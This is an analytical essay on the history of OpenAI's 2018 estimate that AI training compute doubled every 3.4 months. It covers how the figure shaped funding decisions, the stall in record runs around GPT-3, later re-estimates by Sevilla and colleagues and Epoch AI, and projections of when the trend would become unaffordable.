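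The announcement does not include a doubling time. In a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI LP*, the words "computational power" link to *AI and compute*, and the words "experienced firsthand" link to OpenAI's game-playing system OpenAI Five and its language model GPT-2. If the links are original, they suggest that OpenAI cited the trend as background but gave its experience with these two systems as the reason for the decision.

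OpenAI had announced GPT-2 less than a month earlier. This is the first of these documents to give a language model's performance as a reason for spending more on compute. In the terms of section 1, OpenAI had begun to rely on informal evidence of performance scaling, ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their measurements.

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In OpenAI's announcement, Brockman wrote that increasingly powerful AI required "a lot of capital for computational power" (OpenAI, 2019). He listed one advance for each year since 2012, from image recognition to text generation in 2019, and credited all of them to neural networks combined with growing compute. His list starts in the same year as OpenAI's chart, but he does not give the chart's growth rate. Microsoft (2019) presented the deal as a way to extend the large-scale AI abilities of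 Azure, its cloud service.

Fortune (2019) explained OpenAI's need for money without mentioning a trend. OpenAI's rivals belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for computing, and Musk, the largest early donor, had reduced his support when he left the board in early 2018. Either problem would have pushed OpenAI towards outside investors even if the largest training runs had stopped growing.

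A billion dollars was also too little to follow the trend for long. By Carey's figures, the cost of a training run would grow from $10 million in October 2017 to $1 billion in 2.1 to 2.6 years, between November 2019 and May 2020. If OpenAI had spent all of Microsoft's money on one run, it would have kept up with the trend for less than a year after signing the deal, or for one and a half to two years if Carey's starting cost was ten times too high. Altman seems to have understood that OpenAI would need much more. In October 2019 he said that it would "probably" need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019).

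The trend probably supported a decision that OpenAI had several other reasons to make. It helped to explain why the organisation needed billions instead of tens of millions. But the documents from 2017 and 2019 mention specific experiments, rivals and chips far more often than a rate of growth, and none uses the trend to calculate how large the next model should be.

### How outsiders used the figure

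People outside OpenAI mostly repeated its number. The research project AI Impacts recorded it on 17 May 2018, the day after publication, and noted that it had not verified the calculations. News reports were less careful. In *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, iTnews told readers to "expect trend to continue" and said demand was "showing no signs of slowing down". OpenAI had only warned against being confident that growth would stop, and its newest data point was five months old.

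The AI Index, an annual survey of the field based at Stanford University, brought the figure to policymakers. Its December 2019 report repeated OpenAI's doubling times for the periods before and after 2012, so it did not independently confirm them. Brockman told Congress that OpenAI was helping to develop the Index.

Researchers who disliked the trend also used it. In *Green AI* (2019), Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni began with the 300,000-fold increase and treated it as a problem. They warned about carbon emissions and about costs that shut out researchers without rich employers, and noted that each further gain in accuracy seemed to require exponentially more computation. They wanted researchers to report how many operations a result required and to treat efficiency as a goal alongside accuracy.

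Their argument requires only that compute had grown quickly and might keep growing if nobody changed course. The same is true of the recommendation for more public funding of academic research that OpenAI attached to its 2019 addendum. Both proposals would have been sensible whether the doubling time was 3 months or 8. Few people examined the estimate closely, perhaps because very little of what they wanted to do with it depended on the exact rate.

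Jerome Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, made a forecast that depended on the rate of growth. In December 2019 he told Wired that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold each year and could not keep doing so. He said an experiment at the time might cost seven figures, but the cost would not reach nine or ten figures because nobody could afford that. He still agreed that deep learning tended to work better at larger scale.

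If costs grew tenfold a year, a seven-figure training run would become a nine-figure one in two years, so Pesenti was predicting that the trend would break before the end of 2021. His forecast was more useful than most statements about the trend because later events could prove it wrong. The reason he gave was weak, however, because Amazon and Google each had research budgets of more than $16 billion and could afford a nine-figure run, which starts at $100 million. His claim makes more sense as a judgement that the results would not be worth the money. He had relevant experience to judge that, since his own teams trained some of the largest language models of the time.

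### Forecasts by people who set the budgets

Pesenti and Brockman both helped decide how large the next training runs would be, so their predictions partly described what their own organizations intended to do. Pesenti, at Facebook, said that nobody would pay for a $100 million experiment. Brockman told Congress that OpenAI expected the doubling to continue.

Brockman presented OpenAI as an observer in his testimony. Representative Randy Weber asked him how people could train for new jobs if the technology moved so fast. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's transcript, Brockman replied that he did not think "we have much ability to change the timeline", because so many others were involved. He said OpenAI looked at the trends and worked out what would be possible when. Nine months later he and Sutskever announced that OpenAI had decided to scale much faster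 than planned. He may have been right about the field as a whole in 2018, when OpenAI was a small laboratory, but the trend covered only the largest training runs, so a single laboratory could affect it by setting a record.

This circularity affects the forecast much more than the historical estimate. Of the 15 systems on the 2018 chart, OpenAI had built only the Dota program. Google and its sister company DeepMind had built most of the largest ones, so OpenAI could not have produced the 300,000-fold increase through its own spending. Outsiders could check OpenAI's choice of which systems to include, but not what the laboratories meant to spend next.

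A laboratory's statement that it intends to scale can still be good evidence, because it gives outsiders a reason to expect at least one more buyer of compute. Past growth in compute is only weak evidence that growth will continue. The strength of a laboratory's statement depends on whether it has the money, and in June 2018 OpenAI did not. Its entire cloud bill for 2017 was $7.9 million, less than a quarter of the $35 million that AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost at public rental prices. A year later OpenAI had $1 billion from Microsoft and an exclusive arrangement to build supercomputers, which made its stated intention to scale much stronger evidence.

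The doubling time for the years since 2012 came from the same 15 systems in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Brockman's testimony, the conference talk, the AI Index chart and the 2019 addendum. The forward-looking statements came from a small group of colleagues who had believed in rapid growth since at least 2017. The trend was also useful to them for recruiting, since OpenAI ended the 2018 post with an invitation to apply for jobs. These facts don't make the estimate wrong, but they mean that hearing it from five places should not have made anyone much more confident in it than hearing it from one.

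Rival laboratories could also keep the trend going by expecting it to continue. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 GPUs, and he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" through a deal with a chip maker. If each laboratory expects the others to have ten times as much compute next year, each has a reason to buy more, regardless of its own latest results. Such growth can continue for some time without strong evidence of returns, but it can also stop abruptly once the leading buyers no longer expect each other to keep expanding.

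By the end of 2019, Facebook's head of AI expected spending on single experiments to level off within two years, while OpenAI had raised money on the opposite assumption. The trend summarised what both companies and their rivals had done up to 2017, so it could not show which of them would be right about language models. An observer would have learned more by asking what OpenAI had found with GPT-2.

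## GPT-3 and the stall in record training runs, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, so the usual shortcut gives

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Lohn and Musser use 3,640, the figure adopted here. They describe the machine OpenAI used as effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world.

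GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute, 1.96 times the 1,860 that AlphaGo Zero had used 31 months earlier. On these figures the record doubled about once, whereas it would have doubled nine times under the 3.4-month trend. This implies a doubling time of 32 months, which is slower than Moore's law.

GPT-3 may not have set a record. Sevilla and colleagues report that Alex Lyzhov, who revisited OpenAI's chart in early 2021, found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That implies about 2,400 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. Later databases put AlphaGo Zero at about twice Carey's figure of 1,860, which would make it marginally the larger run. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, so either run could have been the larger. The order hardly matters for the trend, because growth over those 31 months was between zero and one doubling.

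Spending on the largest run may even have fallen. Sevilla and colleagues collect outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II) and $4.6 million for GPT-3. They warn that these are rough, and the AlphaGo Zero figure is a public rental price that Google did not pay. But by Carey's figures, a run on trend would have cost $1 billion by May 2020 at the latest, about 200 times the estimate for GPT-3. Jerome Pesenti of Facebook was much closer when he said in December 2019 that a top experiment might cost seven figures but would not reach nine.

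### The same trend from different starting points

How badly the 3.4-month trend failed depends on where the extrapolation starts. From AlphaGo Zero, the forecast for May 2020 is

1,860 × 2^(31/3.4) ≈ 1,030,000 petaflop/s-days,

about 280 times what GPT-3 used. Lohn and Musser instead read the forecast off the fitted line and got 20,000, which is 5.5 times too high. Lyzhov also worked from the line. He wrote that staying on it would take an experiment with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute.

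These forecasts are for different dates, so the table converts them to the same two dates, using February 2021 as the date of Lyzhov's estimate. It also includes the line through the 12 systems in section 2, which passes through about 150 petaflop/s-days in October 2017. All rows are calculated with a doubling time of 3.4 months.

| Starting point | Forecast for May 2020 (petaflop/s-days) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Forecast for February 2021, as a multiple of GPT-3 |
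| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1,030,000 | 280 | 1,800 |
| Line through 12 systems | 83,000 | 23 | 140 |
| Lyzhov's reading of the line | 58,000 | 16 | 100 |
| Lohn and Musser's line | 20,000 | 5.5 | 34 |

Most of Lyzhov's apparent disagreement with Lohn and Musser comes from a nine-month difference in dates, which multiplies the forecast by 6 on the trend. The remaining factor of 3 is less than six months of growth on the trend, and a gap that size is unsurprising when people draw a line through 15 scattered points.

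Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero is a different method from following a trend line, and it gives an earlier date. AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times as much compute as Lohn and Musser's line gives for October 2017, and at this growth rate a 50-fold increase takes 19 months. Their line therefore reaches one million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, 19 months after the extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero does.

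The forecast came close to GPT-3 only because two errors nearly cancelled out. The line started about 50 times below the 2017 record, then rose about 280 times more than the record did. It ended 5.5 times too high, which looks respectable after two and a half years of supposedly tenfold annual growth, since GPT-3 was only about eight months behind the line. Lohn and Musser even wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3", and it does look that way on a logarithmic chart covering eight orders of magnitude.

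Training compute rose about 630,000-fold in the 92 months from AlexNet to GPT-3, a doubling time of 4.8 months. If it had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have risen 140 million-fold.

Farmer and Lafond had found that starting from the latest value gave better forecasts on average, but here it gave by far the worst one. This method treats every jump as permanent, so it works badly if the latest system is a one-off. In 2018 there was some reason to suspect that AlphaGo Zero was one, because it was well above the line and had used its compute largely to play games against itself. A forecaster who excluded AlphaGo Zero would still have overestimated growth.

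There is little evidence of what forecasters outside the laboratories expected before GPT-3. A 2022 essay on the forecasting site Metaculus praises the site's users for predicting the size of the largest training run about a year ahead. By then they knew about GPT-3 and had seen several years without growth in the largest run, so their success does not test the 2018 trend. The essay also gives the largest run as of 2022 as 17 petaflop/s-days, less than 1% of what GPT-3 used, which makes it hard to tell what the users had predicted.

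### Lyzhov's list of large runs

Lyzhov wanted to check whether anyone had trained anything much larger since 2018. He added seven later systems to OpenAI's chart and wrote that, as far as he knew, no experiment had used more compute than those shown. By his count, the compute record less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. He concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

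Apart from GPT-3, he mostly used OpenAI's GPU-time method. For AlphaStar he calculated

12 agents × 44 days × 32 TPU boards × 0.42 petaflop/s × 0.33 ≈ 2,300 petaflop/s-days.

AlphaStar could have reversed Lyzhov's conclusion. An earlier estimate had put AlphaStar's training compute at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 28,000 petaflop/s-days. That is 15 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, which suggested that the trend was roughly on track. The estimate assumed that 600 agents had each trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs. DeepMind's announcement did give those per-agent figures, but Lyzhov thought that DeepMind had added the agents one after another, so few of them could have trained for the full 14 days. He preferred the numbers in DeepMind's later paper, which describes 12 agents that each trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs.

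A correction in the comments lowered the estimate again, to 6 × 10^22 FLOP or about 690 petaflop/s-days, because the 32 TPUs were single chips and not boards of four. GPT-2's compute is uncertain for the same reason. The estimates for AlphaStar therefore differed by a factor of 40. The highest put its training compute at almost eight times GPT-3's, and the lowest at little more than a third of AlphaGo Zero's.

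Some of Lyzhov's other figures need correcting too. He counted four processor cores to a TPUv3 board, which has eight, and this doubled his estimates for four of the systems. His figures for GShard, a Google translation system, are also a tenth of the product of the numbers he multiplied. The table shows his estimates before and after these corrections, which are all arithmetic except the one for AlphaStar.

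| System | Task | Lyzhov's estimate (petaflop/s-days) | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GShard, dense version | translation | 300 | 1,500 |
| Meena | conversation | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 2,300 | 690 |
| Image GPT, largest version | images | 380 | 380 |
| GShard, mixture of experts | translation | 28 | 140 |
| BigGAN | images | 35 | 18 |
| AlphaFold | protein structure | 1 | 1 |

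His conclusion still holds, because no system on the corrected list used nearly as much compute as GPT-3. Neither did OpenAI Five, Brockman's main example before Congress, which Epoch AI estimates used 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 780 petaflop/s-days. By 2020 several laboratories had trained systems with between a third and all of AlphaGo Zero's compute, but none had used much more.

The stall lasted until late 2021. In Epoch AI's list of the runs that used the most chips, the first to exceed GPT-3's compute is Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in October 2021. It took 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 10,000 petaflop/s-days. That was 2.7 times as much as GPT-3 had used 16 and a half months earlier, whereas the trend of doubling every 3.4 months would have given a factor of 29. In the four years since AlphaGo Zero, the record had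 risen between 2.7-fold and 5.4-fold, depending on which figure for AlphaGo Zero is right, compared with the fourfold rise that Moore's law alone would have given.

### Why the record stopped rising

Sevilla and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for slower growth among the largest models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building systems that can train very large models, limited budgets, and large runs that companies kept secret.

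The shortage can explain only part of the stall. In 2021 graphics cards sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price, and a commenter on Lyzhov's post mentioned disrupted supply. But the record had already stood for more than two years before the pandemic. Budgets are a better explanation if the limit was what laboratories were willing to spend. They could clearly have spent more, since OpenAI had raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and GPT-3 seems to have cost a few million. Another commenter questioned whether the spending would be worthwhile, asking what even larger models would be for when research money is finite and has to produce revenue or a meaningful experiment.

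Engineering probably mattered as well. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments before 2018 used only a small part of the computing power available. Once researchers noticed that deep learning improved with scale, they could quickly enlarge training runs by using more of the existing hardware. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP (116 petaflop/s-days), they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to build. This explanation fits OpenAI's 2018 account, in which new ways of using many chips at once drove the steepest part of the curve. If the explanation is right, the 3.4-month trend reflected researchers taking up unused computing power, and it would have slowed even if every laboratory had remained keen on larger models.

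Secret runs are hard to rule out, but they wouldn't count toward the trend as OpenAI defined it, because its chart included only systems with enough published detail to estimate their training compute.

Part of the stall comes from AlphaGo Zero. If one run is far ahead of its time, the record stays flat until other runs catch up, even if their compute keeps growing. Sevilla and colleagues count nine record runs between 2016 and 2022 when they leave out AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master. Including the pair displaces four other systems and leaves seven record runs. The paper says that including the pair lengthens the doubling time of the record to about a year, though its table gives a smaller change, from 7.5 to 8.5 months. The estimate is imprecise anyway with so few points, and the 95% interval for the seven runs is 2.3 to 19.3 months.

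Tracking the ten largest models at any time, instead of only the largest, makes the result less sensitive to one system. By this measure, Epoch AI still finds that growth slowed in about 2018. Afterwards, compute grew 4.2-fold a year excluding the two AlphaGo systems and 3.3-fold including them, or a doubling every 6 to 7 months. These fits run to 2024, so they include the recovery after the stall. They suggest that growth would have slowed even without AlphaGo Zero, which turned the slowdown into a standstill.

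### How language models caught up

While the overall record barely moved, language models grew faster than the trend. GPT-3 used about 3,800 times as much compute as GPT had 23 months earlier (3,640 ÷ 0.96), doubling every 1.9 months. Starting from GPT, the 3.4-month trend gives a forecast of about 105 petaflop/s-days for May 2020, a thirty-fifth of what GPT-3 used. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the same trend gives a forecast 280 times too high.

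Nearly all of this growth used up the headroom described in section 4. Training compute doubled 11.9 times from GPT to GPT-3, and the first 10.9 doublings only brought language models up to AlphaGo Zero's compute. A forecast in June 2018 that language models would match AlphaGo Zero's compute would have been within a factor of 2 of GPT-3's, closer than any of the extrapolations above, although it would not have included a date for the match.

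Language models were already well on their way to matching AlphaGo Zero's training compute before GPT-3. T5 had used a fifth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and three months later, in January 2020, Google presented Meena, a chatbot that had used more than half as much on the corrected estimate.

The pace was also partly due to GPT's small size. Google had already used perhaps 79 petaflop/s-days for its translation system in September 2016. From then, the compute used for the largest language system rose 46-fold in 44 months, doubling every 8 months. GPT was the first of a new kind of model, so its size reflects how little compute OpenAI needed to try out the idea more than how much anyone was then willing to use for language.

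Epoch AI's 2024 finding that growth in language models' training compute slowed once they had caught up is based on the ten largest language models at any time. A single exponential gives growth of about tenfold a year for these models, but a curve that slows in June 2020 fits better in 98% of the samples Epoch AI drew to test it. Epoch AI did not find that a slowing curve fit better for notable language models as a whole. This pattern would be expected if only the largest models had run out of room to grow. Other explanations, including the chip shortage, also fit, because the date of the slowdown is uncertain by more than a year in either direction.

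How OpenAI used the compute matters just as much for model size. GPT-3 had 1,750 times as many parameters as GPT but processed only about twice as many tokens, so nearly all the extra compute went into making the model larger. OpenAI also went from 8 GPUs to 10,000 chips, by Epoch AI's count. In 2018 nobody could have predicted either choice from the compute trend.

Brown and colleagues built a model of this size because they expected it to perform better. They note that each earlier increase in the size of transformer language models had improved results, and that the loss fell smoothly with scale. They thought the ability to learn a task from examples in the input might improve in the same way. In their list of contributions, they credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and used scaling laws to help decide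 how large the model and its dataset should be. This is direct evidence that the expected gains from scale guided the decision. I think those gains are the main reason the compute went to language in 2020, even though OpenAI had spent years describing games as its most demanding work.

GPT-3's results were uneven but good enough to justify the approach. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly when given no examples and 71.2% when given a few, matching or beating systems that other researchers had adapted to the test. It still scored poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

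### Counting better algorithms as well as more compute

Raw compute figures don't measure improvements in how efficiently researchers use compute. OpenAI published a study of these improvements, *AI and Efficiency*, in the same month as GPT-3. The full paper is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Tom Brown was also the lead author of the GPT-3 paper.

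"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of images. The compute for each network was the number of operations per image, multiplied by the number of images and by the number of passes through the data needed to reach that accuracy. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement in hardware over the same period.

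For the best network, EfficientNet-b0, the factor of 44 comes from making 22 times fewer passes through the data, with half as many operations per pass. The result is somewhat sensitive to the method. AlexNet almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those would have reduced the factor to 30. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4.

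Progress was faster in translation. The original transformer needed 61 times less compute to translate as well as the Seq2Seq system of three years earlier, so efficiency doubled every 6 months.

Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute from the 2018 trend by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 and got 7.5 million. They call this growth in effective compute, meaning how much further researchers would have had to scale up the methods of 2012 to get the results of 2018. They describe this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest. The main difficulty is that the two factors come from different tasks, since the 25 is the reduction in compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier and the 300,000-fold growth ends with a Go program. They thought 25 was probably too low for the most advanced systems, because their method misses the gain when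 a new algorithm makes something possible for the first time.

Adjusting for algorithmic progress doesn't remove the stall. If efficiency kept doubling every 16 months, effective compute for the largest run rose about 7.5-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 (1.96 × 2^(31/16)). At the faster rate from translation, it rose about 70-fold. The 3.4-month trend would have produced 560-fold growth in raw compute alone. The adjustment also makes the earlier growth steeper. Effective compute doubled every 2.7 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and every 5 to 11 months afterwards.

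Effective compute should track what AI systems can do more closely than raw compute does, but it predicts their size less well, because a laboratory can use a more efficient algorithm to get better results from a model of the same size or the same results from a smaller one. Brown and colleagues expected algorithmic progress to make models like GPT-3 more efficient over time, and cited the trends Hernandez and Brown had measured in image recognition and translation.

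## The re-estimates of 2022 and the forecasts that growth would end

In early 2022, the 3.4-month doubling time still came from a line through 15 systems, the newest of them four years old. In January, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) projected the trend forward to see when it would become unaffordable. In February, Sevilla and colleagues measured the trend again with many more systems and found a slower rate, which changes most of the dates in the CSET projection.

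### Rebuilding the data set

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each had to learn from data, have reported experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example for having more than 1,000 citations or for its historical importance. The researchers used their judgement to choose papers from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations. They estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods and counted only the final training run.

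They also excluded systems that used unusually little compute, meaning those whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for systems published within a year and a half of them. This removed five systems, mostly from new fields such as poker. OpenAI had no such rule and kept DQN, a low early point that made its trend line steeper.

The intervals below span the middle 95% of doubling times from lines fitted to 1,000 random samples of the data. In each sample, some systems appeared more than once and others not at all, to test how much the results depended on particular systems. Every compute estimate was also multiplied by a random factor between a half and two.

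They found three main trends. Up to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3). From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) across 72 "regular-scale" systems. A group of 16 "large-scale" systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, used far more compute than the rest, but their compute grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1).

Growth rates also differed between fields. Between 2009 and 2022, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language systems (4.1 to 6.2) and every 6.0 months for vision (5.1 to 7.4). The estimates show no consistent trend for games, where the interval for the growth rate includes zero. AlphaGo Zero, which held the record in 2017, came from games, the field with the least regular growth.

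### The original figure roughly replicates

To compare their results with OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues split their data at AlphaZero, the last system on OpenAI's chart.

| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| Regular-scale | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| Large-scale | Sept 2015 to Dec 2017 | 7 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.5 |
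| All | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| Regular-scale | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1 to 6.0 |
| Large-scale | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 15 | 8.7 | 5.4 to 14.6 |
| All | Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 |
| Regular-scale | Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 5.0 to 6.8 |
| Large-scale | Sept 2015 to Feb 2022 | 19 | 10.7 | 7.8 to 27.2 |

A dataset with twice as many systems gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for the period OpenAI studied. The interval around that estimate easily includes OpenAI's 3.4 months, so OpenAI had described 2012 to 2017 about right. But the interval runs from roughly 4-fold to 20-fold growth a year, so the doubling time is much less certain than people implied by quoting it to a tenth of a month.

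Adding the four years after 2017 lengthens the doubling time from 3.4 months to 5.7, which lowers annual growth from 11.5-fold to 4.3-fold. Over five years, training compute would grow about 1,500-fold at the slower rate, compared with 205,000-fold at the faster one.

The 5.7-month doubling time for the whole period is longer than that for either half (3.7 and 4.5 months) because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The line for 2012 to 2017 ends at about 10^21 FLOP, but the line for the later systems starts at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as much. This drop makes a single line through all the data less steep. Comparing 3.7 with 4.5 months leaves out the drop, which would take 16 months to make up at the earlier pace, and so makes the change after 2017 look milder than it was.

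### One trend that slowed, or two trends

Sevilla and colleagues offered two interpretations of the table. The first is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The second is that a few companies began training far larger systems than anyone else in late 2015, and OpenAI fitted one line through both these and the ordinary systems. Training compute for the ordinary systems grew at nearly the same rate throughout, doubling every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after.

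Two slower trends could together produce OpenAI's fast one. If compute doubles every 5.7 months, it grows about 1,700-fold in the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" puts the large-scale systems two to three orders of magnitude above the older trend when they appeared. Multiplying 1,700 by a one-time jump of 100 to 1,000 gives between 170,000 and 1.7 million, and OpenAI's 300,000 is in that range. A straight line fitted to the data spreads the jump over the whole period as a higher growth rate. A forecaster who extends the line then predicts another such jump every five years.

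"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" preferred the reading with two trends because it seemed to fit what happened after 2017 better. Lyzhov had found that a single trend did not continue past that year. The paper attributed the split to a sharp increase in what companies were willing to pay for a few prominent projects.

Neither reason is very strong. The large-scale group was defined after the systems from after 2017 were known, so the good fit is not a successful prediction. The large-scale systems were first picked out by eye, and a cutoff of 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published around the same time was then chosen to reproduce that selection. Lower cutoffs, which admit up to 32 systems instead of 20, change the group's doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the growth rate does not depend much on the cutoff. This does not show that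 there were two distinct groups, since a cutoff would divide any set of systems in two.

Several language models, including NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, were borderline cases. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction, and in their summary they listed the three eras among their "more speculative contributions".

The same group later dropped the definition, and Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* instead tracks the ten largest systems at any time. By that measure, training compute grew 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to June 2020, doubling every 4.3 months. The later analysis partly supports both readings, because growth slowed around 2018 for the largest systems but showed no clear change for notable systems as a whole.

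### What AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero do to the fit

A simpler objection to the large-scale trend is that two DeepMind systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, may account for much of its slowness. They used exceptional amounts of compute in the first half of the period from 2015 to 2022, and high points near the start of a series flatten the trend line. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of OpenAI's chart, where a high point makes the line steeper. Epoch AI found the same effect among frontier models, where the two systems made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. They could therefore explain part of the original trend's speed and part of its apparent slowdown.

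Sevilla and colleagues tested this on record runs from 2016 to 2022. Removing the pair shortens the doubling time by only a month, to 7.5 months, but the line then fits much better, accounting for 93% of the variation in (logarithmic) compute instead of 66%. The very wide interval around the doubling time also shrinks. The paper gives the new interval as 6.1 to 7.1 months, which must contain a misprint, because its upper end is below the median of 7.6. The interval for the slope, 0.3 to 0.6 powers of ten a year, implies about 6 to 12 months.

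The compute used in record runs had doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, so without the two AlphaGo systems the pace barely changed. However, the line for the later records starts at about 10^21 FLOP, some 300 times higher than the end of the earlier line at about 3 × 10^18. This supports the idea of a jump around 2015, but only modestly, because there are just seven records before it and nine after. Epoch AI's top-ten measure still shows a slowdown after 2018 without the AlphaGo systems. The two tests give different results on whether growth slowed, but in neither does compute double every 3.4 months after 2017, with or without AlphaGo.

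### When the trend would cost more than the US economy

Lohn and Musser took the 3.4-month doubling as given and asked how long anyone could pay for it. Carey had done the same in 2018, using company research budgets and a share of GDP as spending limits. Lohn and Musser estimated the cost from Google's rental prices for its TPU chips and compared it with the cost of famous scientific projects.

At its advertised top speed, a TPUv3 took about 57 hours to perform one petaflop/s-day, which cost about $450. (That works out to 0.42 petaflop/s and about $8 an hour, so the price must be for a board of four chips.) At that rate, GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million. Real chips run well below their top speed, and in a note the authors called $4.6 million more likely. They deliberately used the low price to avoid exaggerating how soon the money would run out.

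By the end of 2021, the trendline called for a model trained with just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. From there, with prices held constant, it passes each of these sums within five years:

| Comparison | Cost | Date when one training run would cost as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Ignition Facility, a laser-fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
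| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | the whole economy | June 2026 |

The Apollo figure is doubtful. Lohn and Musser put the programme at 2.2% of GDP a year, while Carey had put NASA's spending in the same period at about 0.5%. Using Carey's figure, the trend passes Apollo's share of GDP about seven months earlier, which does not affect the argument.

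Falling compute prices would have delayed the limit by only months. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, the cost of following the trend would reach GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If the doubling took two years, it would reach GDP in May 2027. The paper gave reasons to doubt that prices were falling even that fast. Rental prices for most GPUs had not changed for years, and NVIDIA's newest chip offered only about 5% more standard-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 model. Most of the recent gains had come from less precise arithmetic, which let the newest chips train networks two to three times as fast as in 2017. OpenAI had counted operations regardless of their precision, so those gains do make the trend cheaper to follow, at least until the arithmetic becomes too imprecise to use.

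Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already broken. That conclusion is sound, and even large errors in the prices would barely change it. If real costs were three times as high, each date would come only five months earlier.

Their account of the past is much weaker. They claimed that the 3.4-month doubling had continued almost unbroken up to GPT-3, but compute had doubled every 4.8 months between AlexNet and GPT-3. If it had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have reached GPT-3's level by early 2018.

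The difference matters because the dates depend far more on the growth rate than on prices. The next table starts from GPT-3's actual compute in May 2020, at Lohn and Musser's price of $1.65 million, and keeps prices constant. It assumes a GDP of about $20 trillion, growing by 3% a year (arithmetic).

| Doubling time | Cost of the National Ignition Facility | Cost of a year of Apollo | US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
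| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 |
| 4.8 months (AlexNet to GPT-3) | 2024 | 2027 | about 2030 |
| 5.7 months (all systems, 2012 to 2022) | 2025 | about 2029 | 2031 |
| 10.7 months (large-scale systems) | 2030 | 2036 | 2042 |

None of the growth rates in the table can continue forever, but the time left ranges from a few years to two decades. Falling prices also matter more at the slower rates. If training compute doubles every 10.7 months and the price of compute halves every two years, the cost of a training run doubles every 19 months.

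### Limits on chips and on engineering

Lohn and Musser also asked whether enough chips existed. Manufacturers had shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021, and NVIDIA accounted for 15% of them, a rate of about 75 million a year. Since 37% of NVIDIA's revenue came from data centres, they assumed that 37% of its chips went there too, or 28 million. NVIDIA had about 80% of the data-centre market, so they estimated that data centres received roughly 35 million chips a year in total.

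On these numbers, training a model on the trendline at the end of 2025 would take every such chip in every cloud data centre for three years, which is about as long as the chips last.

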